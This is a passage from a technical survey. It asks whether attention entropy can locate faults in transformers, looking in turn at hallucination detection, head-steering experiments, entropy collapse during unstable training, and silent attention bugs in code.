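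The D-LEAF paper also reports an intervention on heads, separate from its entropy rule. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer of LLaVA-7B by attention mass on the image and suppressed 15% of them, or about five per layer. Suppressing the heads with the most image attention roughly doubled the hallucination rate. Suppressing those with the least lowered it, but also made the captions shorter and reduced F1. This is solid evidence that heads which attend to the image help, as a group, to keep absent objects out of captions. The plot also shows a random condition, which the paper doesn't discuss. Because the experiment suppressed heads in every layer at once, it supports using IAF to rank heads but doesn't test using LIAE to choose layers.

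Correcting one layer and correcting many both seem to reduce hallucination. *ONLY* intervenes in a single layer, and it lowered LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level hallucination rate from 26.2% to 20.0% with captions of up to 64 tokens and from 55.0% to 49.8% with up to 128. If correcting one layer brings some improvement and D-LEAF gets a larger one by correcting many, an improvement after correction is weak evidence about where the fault was.

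*DEGAP*, an entropy-guided method from 2026, selects layers dynamically during decoding, based on a layer-by-layer analysis of how perturbing attention to the image affects the model. It chooses each word by contrasting the original predictions with a second set made with the perturbed attention. The method aims to improve captions and answers, not to diagnose faults, but measuring what a layer does before selecting it is a sounder basis for locating faults than a running minimum.

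## Wrong answers in text-only language models

Wrong answers to quiz questions are easier to label than hallucinated objects. With an answer key, researchers can automatically mark thousands of a model's answers and measure how well an attention score separates right answers from wrong ones. The best scores now do this about as well as classifiers that use the model's hidden states. But an answer key only shows whether an answer is wrong, so researchers can't use it to test whether a score locates the layer where the error arose.

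Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) is a well-known early method for detecting statements that a supplied document does not support. For each attention head, it computes the ratio of attention on the given context to attention on the words the model has already generated, then trains a small classifier on these ratios. *AggTruth* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for detecting hallucinations during generation, but criticizes the ratio for counting the whole prompt, including the system instructions and the question, because rewording the prompt may then change the result.

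### Head Entropy and its argument from training

Lookback Lens measures where heads attend. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely they spread their attention. Their method, Head Entropy, has four steps:

1. For every head and every token, it computes the Rényi-2 entropy $H_2$ of the attention weights and converts it to $1 - e^{-H_2}$, which equals $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$.
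2. It averages this value over a section of the text, such as the question, the model's reasoning or the answer.
3. It collects the averages into a list with one number per head, which means 448 numbers for the smallest model in the study and 4,096 for the largest.
4. It either takes the plain mean of the list, with a minus sign so that a higher score predicts a correct answer, or trains a logistic regression on the whole list.

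The converted value is 0 when all the attention is on one token and approaches 1 as attention spreads. Equal weights over 5 tokens give 0.80, and equal weights over 100 tokens give 0.99. The value therefore changes much more when a sharp head becomes diffuse than when a diffuse head becomes more diffuse.

Ostmeier and colleagues chose this form because it equals the trace of the softmax's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how much each attention weight would change if the scores behind it changed slightly:

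$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = \sum_j a_j(1-a_j) = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2$$

For a head with 0.99 of its weight on one token, the trace of the softmax Jacobian is about 0.02, so a small change in the scores barely moves the weights. During training, the gradients that adjust a head's queries and keys pass through this same matrix, which is why sharp attention patterns tend to stay as they are. The researchers hypothesize that training has settled the patterns behind well-learned associations. A diffuse pattern would then suggest that the model is relying on something it hasn't learned well, so higher entropy should go with more errors.

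They tested the hypothesis on five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using 1,000 trivia questions. Between each pair of successive checkpoints, they selected the 10% of questions whose correct answers had gained the most probability. The trace for these questions was lower than for the middle 80% in every interval (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²). The pooled effect was only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, so learning seems to sharpen attention, but very slightly.

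However, "settled" doesn't mean "correct", because the trace, like entropy, doesn't depend on which tokens receive the weight. The size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge they don't measure.

Diffuse attention can also be part of how a head normally works, as in the useful high-entropy heads that Chen, Chen and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B. Head Entropy could still work as a detector, because a head that is always diffuse could become more diffuse when the model is wrong. But the most diffuse head in a wrong answer is not necessarily the one that failed.

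Attention sinks complicate the measure further. If a head gives a sink 0.9 of its weight and spreads the rest evenly over 99 tokens, its trace is 0.19. If it puts the remaining 0.1 on a single word, the trace is 0.18. In such a head, the measure depends mostly on the sink's share and changes little with what the head does with the meaningful tokens. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) argue that earlier attention-based detectors implicitly depend on sinks, and derive a mathematical relationship between those detectors and sink scores. Their own detector computes its scores from attention weights alone, yet its classifier relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, which can add substantially to the residual stream.

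### How well Head Entropy detects errors

Ostmeier and colleagues tested five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters: three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages), MedMCQA (medical multiple choice), FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and MATH. They trained classifiers on the first three datasets and held out FEVER and MATH to test transfer to new tasks.

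The table gives average AUROC for Head Entropy and three competing methods. The ICR statistic measures how the residual stream changes from layer to layer.

| Measure | No training | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Trained on one dataset, tested on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Entropy | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
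| ICR | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Within one dataset, attention entropies are as informative as hidden states. On a new dataset, the hidden-state classifier loses most of its advantage over chance, while Head Entropy falls to the level of its untrained mean. (According to the paper's main text, the untrained mean only matches a transferred hidden-state classifier, at 0.739. The appendix gives that classifier 0.62, so 0.739 is probably the score of the transferred Head Entropy classifier.) *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) offers an explanation for the drop: classifiers trained on hidden states tend to learn correlations specific to one task instead of a general signal of confidence.

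Untrained Head Entropy also did better on average than the model's output probabilities (0.646) and the certainty the model stated when asked (0.655). Its score varied widely between models. It scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models, but only 0.536, barely above chance, on Llama-3.1-8B, where output probabilities scored 0.723.

Yet a classifier trained on the same Llama model's entropies reached 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA. The entropies evidently contain information about errors that is lost when they are averaged over heads. One likely reason is that entropy rises with errors in some heads and falls in others, which would contradict the predicted direction. Another is that only a few heads are informative, and averaging them with the rest hides their effect. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the weak result as an open question, and note that Llama is the only model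 that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

Cut-off answers may contribute to the high scores on the reasoning models. The team limited outputs to 768 tokens and removed cut-off answers from the training data but not the test data. These answers usually lack a conclusion and presumably count as wrong, so a detector could do well by recognising unfinished text. On MedMCQA, the reasoning averaged 368 to 519 tokens and untrained Head Entropy scored 0.81. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the reasoning averaged 154 to 316 tokens and the scores were 0.69 and 0.67. Reporting AUROC for finished answers alone would show how much of the difference comes from truncation.

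### Attention entropy against hidden states

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, got a much worse result for attention entropy. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four collections of true and false answers, a linear classifier on the hidden state of a single layer had an AUROC of at least 0.904 for every model and collection. Attention entropy, averaged over heads and taken from the best of three layers, had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.77 on three of the collections.

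Much of the disagreement with Ostmeier and colleagues probably arises because the two studies made different comparisons. Aiersilan compared a trained classifier that takes thousands of numbers as input with a single untrained number, whereas Ostmeier and colleagues gave both kinds of feature the same type of classifier. The studies also used different kinds of answers. Aiersilan took them from the benchmarks, so the models read the false answers but did not write them. A classifier that works well on false text a model has read may not work well on the model's own mistakes.

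The fourth collection, HaluEval, supplies a passage with the relevant evidence. Attention entropy scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on it, and the first layer was the best in all three models. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. That can be only part of the explanation, because in the first layer attention has not yet moved any context between tokens. The query of the last answer token therefore depends only on that token and its position. It can match similar words in the passage, but it can't reflect what the answer as a whole claims. If HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer than the true ones, or to end in different words, first-layer entropy would reflect that difference.

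The first layer is the best place to detect these errors, but they did not arise there or in any other layer, because the models did not generate the false answers.

Hidden states have the same limitation. Aiersilan's classifiers worked best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and at layers 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen, except on a synthetic test where classifiers at many layers were nearly perfect. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that information about hallucinations is spread throughout the network. (Its "attention probe" is a separate classifier that learns how to pool hidden states and doesn't read the model's own attention weights.) An engineer can use a peak at layer 15 to decide where to attach a detector.

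Some detectors combine attention with other signals. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained one classifier on hidden states, output probabilities and the change in attention between neighbouring layers, and tested it in English and Arabic on six models. Accuracy fell in every model when the training and test languages differed. Since the classifier received all the features together, those scores don't isolate attention's contribution.

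*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) records attention entropy at every token generated during a piece of reasoning, averages it over the heads, and correlates the result with the accuracy of each step. This kind of analysis needs to control for position, because the maximum possible entropy rises with every new token. If later steps also go wrong more often, entropy will correlate with errors even if attention has nothing to do with them.

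### Why a large weight does not identify the faulty head

A logistic regression on all the heads gives each head a weight, but a large weight doesn't establish that the head is faulty. Ostmeier and colleagues examined their classifier with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and found that heads in the middle layers contributed most to its predictions. However, SHAP values explain the classifier, which is a separate model from the one that made the mistake.

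Take two heads whose entropies rise and fall together. Head A, in layer 12, is supposed to retrieve a date from a passage, and when it fails, the answer is wrong. Head B, in layer 20, attends to whatever A retrieved, but nothing that B writes affects the answer. When A fails, both heads become diffuse. Let $c$ stand for how badly the retrieval failed. The recorded entropies, suitably scaled, are

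$$x_A = c + e_A, \qquad x_B = c + e_B$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent noise. Suppose A's entropy also varies a lot with the layout of the passage, so that $e_A$ has a standard deviation of 1, while $e_B$ has one of 0.5. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the best estimate of $c$ weights each head by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for A and 4 for B. A classifier trained to predict the error will therefore give B about four times the weight of A, because B is the cleaner indicator. Removing B would leave the answer wrong, and repairing A would fix it.

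If the two heads' entropies are nearly identical, the split of weight between the heads is arbitrary, as it is for layers. The L1 penalty that Ostmeier and colleagues use doesn't determine the split, because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. In practice, such a penalty often keeps one head from a correlated group and sets the weights of the others to zero, so a weight of zero is not evidence that a head is working properly.

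Even a head that is unrelated to errors can get a large weight. Suppose head A's entropy equals $c$ plus the length of the text, and the entropy of a third head, C, equals the length alone. The classifier can recover $c$ by giving A a weight of 1 and C a weight of −1. If length is unrelated to errors, C's entropy does not predict them by itself.

Attention heads in real models seem to overlap in this way. When Ostmeier and colleagues started with the final layer and added five layers at a time, AUROC levelled off well before they had included every layer.

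In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) analysed the outputs of attention heads rather than their attention weights. They found that most heads carry information about whether the model will answer a maths problem correctly. They then tried to improve the answers by steering, an intervention in which they added a vector to a head's output. The vector points from the head's average activity on wrong answers towards its average on right ones.

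An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, steers the heads whose activity best predicts the property of interest. Dutta and colleagues tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Steering the heads that best predicted correctness lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42.4% to 23.6% and Qwen3-4B's from 55.2% to 30.6%.

Their method scores a head by how much the steering vector would promote the first words typical of correct answers, which is a form of projection onto the output. Steering the top eight heads raised accuracy to 45.2% and 77.8%. In a controlled test on Llama, steering the selected heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering eight random heads from the same layer raised it to 41.1%. This gap of about four points on 500 problems is modest, but on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, steering a single head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%.

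These heads are causally important, but they probably aren't where the wrong answers come from. The prompt called for a direct answer, but steering made the model open with "To", as in "To find the total", and write out a short derivation. The heads are therefore a good place to trigger step-by-step working, but the failed calculation it replaces could be anywhere in the network. Where the selected heads are also depends partly on the method. They were in Llama's last layer and Qwen's last two, but the score is not reliable for comparing heads at different depths because it ignores how later layers transform a head's output.

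### Steadfast and Wavering Heads

Papers on wrong answers also use "entropy" for distributions other than attention weights. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) applies the logit lens after every layer and computes the entropy of the next-word prediction over the whole vocabulary. It reports that the resulting profile correlates with whether two small models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. In another experiment, the same kind of profile identified the type of task with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. The multiple-choice questions covered 57 subjects of varying difficulty, so a classifier might predict some errors by recognising a hard subject.

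Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, a paper in the *Findings* of the ACL conference, calculate entropy over the answer options. They study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At each step, they multiply a head's output by the model's final matrix, keep only the logits for the option letters, and apply a softmax:

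$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{z_{k'}}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $z_k$ is what the head adds to the logit of option $k$. With four options, the option entropy can't exceed 1.39 nats. It can be high even when the head's attention is very sharp, and low even when the attention is diffuse.

Steadfast Heads have consistently low option entropy and favour one letter throughout the reasoning, while Wavering Heads have consistently high option entropy. To select them, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the entropies within each question to run from 0 to 1. A head qualified as steadfast on a question if its entropy was below 0.05 for at least 60% of the steps, including at least 10 in a row, and averaged no more than 0.25. The criteria for wavering mirror these. They then selected the 30 heads of each kind that qualified most often over 40 questions.

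Many Wavering Heads may have nothing to do with the options, although they have been interpreted as keeping competing answers open. A head that adds 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 to the four logits has almost no influence on the choice, yet its entropy is within 0.0001 of the maximum. The "Steadfast" label is open to similar doubt, since three of the Steadfast Heads shown for Qwen3-8B are in the first layer, where the model can't have worked out an answer. A head with a fixed preference for one letter would look the same as one that had settled on an answer.

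The team's main experiment trained 30 heads of one kind and froze the rest of the model. The table gives the percentage accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Parts trained | LLaMA-2-7B: CoT-Collection | AQUA-RAT | ARC-CoT | Qwen3-8B: CoT-Collection | AQUA-RAT | ARC-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 20.4 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 53.1 | 71.0 |
| Whole model | 70.9 | 27.5 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 55.5 | 79.0 |
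| 30 Wavering Heads | 69.6 | 25.9 | 59.0 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 80.0 |
| 30 Steadfast Heads | 65.9 | 24.4 | 48.0 | 82.2 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| 30 random heads | 66.4 | 22.9 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 79.3 |

According to the abstract, tuning 30 Wavering Heads recovers over 98% of the performance of full tuning. This matches the LLaMA-2 results on CoT-Collection, where tuning Wavering Heads scores 69.6 and full tuning scores 70.9. By the same calculation, tuning random heads recovers 94%, and the model already reaches 76% of full-tuning performance before any tuning. Tuning Wavering Heads therefore achieves 92% of the improvement from full tuning, and tuning random heads achieves 73%. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, tuning LLaMA-2's Wavering Heads reaches only 94% of the fully tuned accuracy.

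The choice of heads seems to matter for LLaMA-2, since none of three random draws matched the Wavering Heads on any benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, most of the benefit seems to come from training a few heads instead of the whole model, whichever heads they are. Tuning random heads beat full tuning on all three benchmarks, and tuning Wavering Heads beat tuning random ones by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Differences that small may be noise. The paper gives no spread for Qwen3-8B's random heads, but the standard deviation between repeated runs with LLaMA-2's random heads was 1.3 to 1.6 points.

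The experiment measures where training is effective, and gives little information about where wrong answers arise. Zhang and colleagues selected heads without comparing right answers with wrong ones, and they leave a breakdown by type of error to future work. Their lists of heads also change too little between questions to identify the head behind one particular mistake. When they split the 40 questions in half at random, the head rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.973, and lists drawn from different benchmarks shared 16 to 24 of their 30 heads. Even when training a Wavering Head corrects an answer, the head may have learned to compensate for an error that a frozen feed-forward block still makes.

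## Unstable training and the collapse of attention entropy

A model that gives one wrong answer usually still works on other questions, but a training failure affects the whole model and may mean losing the run. Zhai and colleagues found entropy collapse, a drop in attention entropy towards zero, alongside such failures. The collapse is easy to detect, but it could be a cause or a side effect of the failure, and the problem may have started in a different layer from the one that shows it. Researchers can test whether the collapse is a cause by forcing entropy down or holding it up during training.

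### How growing weights sharpen attention

A head's scores are products of queries and keys, so doubling both the query and the key matrix multiplies every score by 4. Doubling both again multiplies the original scores by 16. Suppose four tokens start with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0:

| Scores multiplied by | Attention weights | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.345, 0.256, 0.209, 0.189 | 1.36 |
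| 4 | 0.655, 0.197, 0.089, 0.059 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.991, 0.008, 0.0003, 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the softmax turns a mild preference into near-total concentration on one token.

Attention normally sharpens somewhat during training, so a slow decline in entropy is not a sign of a fault. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) links low-entropy attention to the way gradient-based training acts on the softmax. Zhai and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily even in a stable image-classification run.

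Zhai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on entropy. It depends on spectral norms; the spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of $W_K W_Q^{\top}$, the product of the key and query matrices, times the spectral norm of $XX^{\top}$, where $X$ holds the layer's input vectors. For $T$ tokens, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$,

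$$H(A_i) \ge \log\bigl(1+(T-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

With 100 tokens, the highest possible entropy is 4.61 nats. The bound guarantees at least 2.48 nats when $\sigma = 5$, but only 0.05 when $\sigma = 10$ and almost nothing when $\sigma = 20$, so moderate growth in the weights can remove the guarantee. Large weights make collapse possible but not certain, because some inputs and weights reach the bound exactly while others with the same $\sigma$ have much higher entropy.

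### Where collapse appeared

To control the growth of the weights, Zhai and colleagues designed σReparam, which replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm of $W$, and $\gamma$ is a single number that starts at 1 and changes during training. The matrix can still take any value, but its norm now depends only on $\gamma$. They argue that without this change, common optimisers such as Adam tend to make the norms of large matrices grow rapidly.

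The experiments with σReparam covered image classification, self-supervised image learning, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. One image classifier was trained with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup (an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually). Seven of the eight runs diverged without σReparam. With σReparam and no layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the vectors in the residual stream, all eight trained successfully and averaged 81.4% accuracy.

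In translation, whether training failed depended on depth and where the model applied layer normalisation. Post-LN models normalise after each block adds its output, and pre-LN models normalise before each block. DeepNorm is a post-LN design that also rescales the residual connections. The table shows how many of three runs failed when the encoder and decoder each had the stated number of layers.

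| Model | 6 layers | 18 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-LN | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Post-LN with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepNorm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepNorm with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 100 layers, adding σReparam made DeepNorm more stable, but it scored 28.0 BLEU on the test set, compared with 29.2 for the one ordinary DeepNorm run that did not diverge.

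The location of the collapse varied. In the image classifier with a doubled learning rate, attention entropy fell to near zero throughout the model. In the 18-layer post-LN translation model, entropy collapsed in the encoder's attention and in the attention connecting the decoder to the encoder. The failed run differed from the successful ones only in its random seed. In 100-layer DeepNorm models, entropy could collapse in the first layers, the last layers or both.

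Zhai and colleagues saw neither collapse nor instability in their 32-layer language model, perhaps because the left-to-right mask makes collapse less likely. But the mask doesn't seem to rule it out. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) examines failed training in several kinds of transformer, including a GPT model, and reports that attention entropy was almost zero when models crashed.

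Entropy collapse and training failure don't always occur together. A 50-layer DeepNorm model had a small entropy collapse in its encoder but recovered and trained well. The 50-layer post-LN models failed with vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal became too weak to change some layers. Entropy collapsed in some deep layers but stayed constant in layers that were not learning. An alarm based on low entropy would have gone off unnecessarily in the DeepNorm run and would not have flagged those stalled layers.

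### Forcing entropy down and holding it up

Zhai and colleagues forced entropy down in an image classifier by abruptly multiplying the attention scores in every layer by 10. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup, entropy in the first block dropped to near zero and training became unstable. The curvature of the loss surface also exceeded the estimated stability limit for their optimiser, AdamW, which is 38 divided by the learning rate. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than a model trained without the change.

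They also varied the size of the change at epoch 10. Multiplying the scores by more than about 6.7 destabilised training, while smaller increases caused only a moderate, temporary drop in entropy. Dividing the scores by 100 raised entropy and hurt performance, but the model recovered. An abrupt change alone was therefore not enough to destabilise training.

This is good evidence that sharpening attention can cause instability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because multiplying the scores also changes the gradients that reach the query and key matrices. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the causal relationship is unclear. The success of σReparam doesn't establish causation either, because they applied the method to the feed-forward blocks as well as to attention. Neither experiment can show which layer instability starts in, because both changed all layers at once.

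Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, held entropy up more directly. They trained transformers to estimate the long-term reward of actions in control tasks. Without intervention, larger models had lower attention entropy and performed worse. On one group of five tasks, the success rate fell from 46% with 0.4 million parameters to 6% with 26 million. The team then added a term to the training loss:

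$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha^{l}H^{l}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H^l$ is the average entropy of layer $l$, and $\alpha^l$ sets how strongly training pushes that entropy up. $\alpha^l$ rises when the layer's entropy is below a target and falls when it is above. Removing only the entropy term from the 26-million-parameter model greatly reduced performance. Sharing one $\alpha$ across all layers also made results worse, which suggests that layers need different amounts of correction.

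The TQL experiment is stronger evidence about entropy than the σReparam results, because the added term acts on entropy directly. However, the experiment measured success on control tasks, and small models that estimate rewards may behave differently from large language models. Applying the term to one layer at a time would show whether preventing collapse in a particular layer is enough.

Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, make the stronger claim that collapse ultimately causes instability. They attribute the collapse to the softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the attention scores. They argue that as attention concentrates, the norm of the matrix of attention weights increases and gradients explode.

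*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) points out that pre-LN and post-LN models use the same softmax, so an analysis of the softmax alone can't explain why one design is more stable. In the translation experiments, all the pre-LN models trained, while post-LN models began to fail at 18 layers.

### When attention is too uniform

The opposite failure is rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical. Uniform attention encourages this because, when every token attends equally to all tokens, a head writes the same average of the value vectors at every position. The residual stream slows the collapse because each token keeps its previous vector, but many such layers can still make the vectors alike.

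According to Zhai and colleagues, earlier work found that rank collapse makes the gradients of queries and keys vanish, whereas entropy collapse tends to come with large gradients. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that poorly chosen starting weights can lead to either failure. Both very high and very low attention entropy can therefore indicate a problem.

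But entropy alone doesn't show whether tokens are becoming alike. The table compares three attention patterns over four tokens. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows of attention weights.

| Pattern | Entropy of each row | Rank | Spectral norm | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token attends equally to all four | 1.39 | 1 | 1 | Same for every token |
| Every token attends only to token 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Same for every token |
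| Each token attends only to itself | 0 | 4 | 1 | Can differ between tokens |

Qi and colleagues found both zero-entropy patterns in practice. They observed what they call benign collapse, in which each token attends to itself, in a model that was training normally. In malignant collapse, which usually accompanied a crash, attention was concentrated and had low rank, as when all tokens attend to the same one. Entropy alone can't distinguish the two, so a monitor should also record the rank of the attention matrix or the similarity of its rows.

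The table also suggests why malignant collapse could be more dangerous. When all $n$ tokens attend to the same one, the attention matrix has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{n}$, or 10 for 100 tokens, compared with 1 when each token attends to itself. In the malignant case, gradients from all positions add up at the shared token, which fits Hong and Lee's account of exploding gradients.

However, Zhai and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a state in which the attention matrix keeps a high rank. The two teams may have observed different kinds of collapse, or the same kind at different stages.

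Tokens can also become alike without training crashing. Masumura and Taki trained an ordinary 350-million-parameter GPT-2 and found that many pairs of tokens in layers 12 and 24 had almost parallel vectors. Their modified version, which passes attention scores between layers, kept the tokens more distinct and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.85 to 19.61. Comparing token vectors directly is therefore a better test for rank collapse than checking for high entropy.

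In reinforcement learning for reasoning, diffuse attention may be a greater concern than entropy collapse. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) links fragile training to tokens whose attention is spread over many positions, particularly when training uses only selected tokens. It also warns against treating the standard deviation of entropy values as a direct measure of instability.

### Limits on scores and updates

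Some training methods limit attention scores before they can grow too large. Qi and colleagues mention query-key normalisation among the established changes to the transformer, citing papers from 2020 and 2023. In its simplest form, it divides each query and key by its length and multiplies their dot product by a scale $g$:

$$s_{ij} = g\,\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert}$$

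Every score then lies between $-g$ and $g$, however large the query and key matrices become. With $g = 2$ and 100 tokens, no token can receive more than about 36% of the attention. With $g = 10$, one token can receive almost all of it. If the model learns $g$ during training, the protection can weaken as $g$ grows.

Score clipping limits attention scores directly. A smooth version replaces each score $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$, which keeps it between $-c$ and $c$. A cap of 50 would bound the scores but wouldn't prevent entropy collapse, because a highest score of 9.6 was enough to bring entropy down to 0.05 in the four-token example. Another approach is to shrink a head's query and key matrices whenever its largest score passes a limit. Logging which heads reach the limit would also help with diagnosis, since scores can keep growing after entropy is close to zero.

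Qi and colleagues instead limit how fast the weights can change. Their optimiser reduces the learning rate for a matrix if an update's spectral norm is too large relative to that of the matrix. The limit is usually 0.4% or 0.5% per step. Without warmup, their optimiser trained an 86-million-parameter image model to 80.58% accuracy, against 80.22% for the standard optimiser with warmup. On a 125-million-parameter GPT model, its loss was 2.840, against 2.848 for the standard optimiser with warmup. Training with the standard optimiser crashed without warmup.

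They attribute these crashes to the product of the query and key matrices, which came to stretch vectors strongly in only a few directions. In one failed run, the product's spectral norm reached about 200,000. Their optimiser's success is consistent with this explanation, but it also limits updates to other weight matrices.

### Does the first layer to collapse cause the failure?

An engineer who records entropy separately for each layer can see which layer's entropy drops first, if the measurements are frequent enough. If several layers collapse within 50 training steps, measuring every 1,000 steps will make them appear to collapse at the same time. The engineer also needs to compare each layer's entropy with its own earlier values, because some healthy layers have low entropy.

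The first layer whose entropy drops may still not be the source of the fault. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which overly similar token vectors lead to low-rank updates of a layer's query and key weights. The layer's attention then collapses, which makes the vectors it passes on even more similar. Layer 12 could therefore collapse because of the vectors it receives from layer 11, even if layer 11's entropy has not yet crossed the alarm threshold. A high learning rate can also destabilise many layers, and the first to collapse may just be the most sensitive.

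Zhai and colleagues plotted entropy for every layer in their speech and translation models, but they did not test whether the first layer to collapse caused the divergence. One could test this by restarting a failed run from a checkpoint saved before the collapse and keeping entropy from collapsing in that layer alone. If training then succeeds, and doing the same for a randomly chosen layer doesn't help, that layer's collapse was at least necessary for the failure. The test would need several random seeds, because Zhai and colleagues' 18-layer translation model could succeed or fail with identical settings.

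Entropy is also calculated without the value vectors, which can contribute to instability. Baek's *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* proposes three measures for predicting when and where rounding errors grow in models trained with low-precision arithmetic. They cover the scale of the scores, the sensitivity of the softmax and the conditioning of the value matrix (how unevenly it stretches vectors in different directions). A layer whose errors grow because of its value matrix could have normal attention entropy throughout.

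## Coding mistakes and corrupted weights with a known location

Studies of coding mistakes and corrupted weights are the most direct tests of localisation, because researchers can check a diagnosis against the known location of the fault. Either a developer has already fixed the bug or an experimenter introduced the fault. By contrast, nobody knows in advance which layer is to blame when a training run diverges or a caption mentions a table that isn't in the image. Attention entropy plays only a small part in studies of known faults. The largest study uses it as one of many measurements, and the method that locates faults most precisely doesn't use it.

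### Why attention faults stay silent

The taxonomy by Jahan and colleagues sorts 292 attention-specific faults into seven categories with 25 root causes. Masks, projections and scores account for about 60% of the faults. Another 18.5% concern attention kernels, the optimised routines that compute attention on particular hardware, and 11.6% concern information about token positions. The rest are in the cache of keys and values that a model keeps while generating text (7.9%) or in the choice of attention variant (2.1%).

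Silent and latent faults make up 36% of the total, about twice the share the team found in a sample of older kinds of network. One reason is that the softmax turns even wrong scores into weights that look valid. A mask with the right shape but the wrong contents also raises no error. Software libraries can introduce silent faults too. In one case, a default setting turned off relative attention in DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, so the model behaved like ordinary BERT.

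*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a bug in Hugging Face Diffusers, an open-source library for image-generating models. A function in the library merged a layer's query, key and value matrices into one larger matrix for speed. It kept the three original matrices so that LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices, could still attach to them, but the model then computed attention with the merged matrix only. Anyone who fine-tuned the model with LoRA was therefore training parameters that had no effect on its output. Nothing crashed and no value became infinite, so the model's unchanged behavior after fine-tuning was almost the only visible sign of the bug.

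For any given input, the heads attended exactly as they did in the original model, so their entropies were those of a working model and would not have stood out as too high or too low. The bug showed only as a lack of change during fine-tuning. Detecting that requires comparing the run with a fine-tuning run that worked, or checking whether the projections in use are being updated.

One rule in the taxonomy uses attention entropy. It flags a possible mask fault if entropy is below 0.1, if a position index runs past the end of the text, or if a row of weights doesn't sum to 1. According to Jahan and colleagues, the rule covers 25 of the 73 mask faults, and 91% of the faults that fit it are mask faults. Because the dataset contains only faults, the 91% measures how well the rule separates mask faults from other faults, and the rule might also flag many healthy models. A healthy head that gives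 more than about 99% of its weight to an attention sink can have an entropy below 0.1. The check on row sums is much safer, because correct rows sum to 1 in every model, apart from rounding.

### A benchmark of inserted faults

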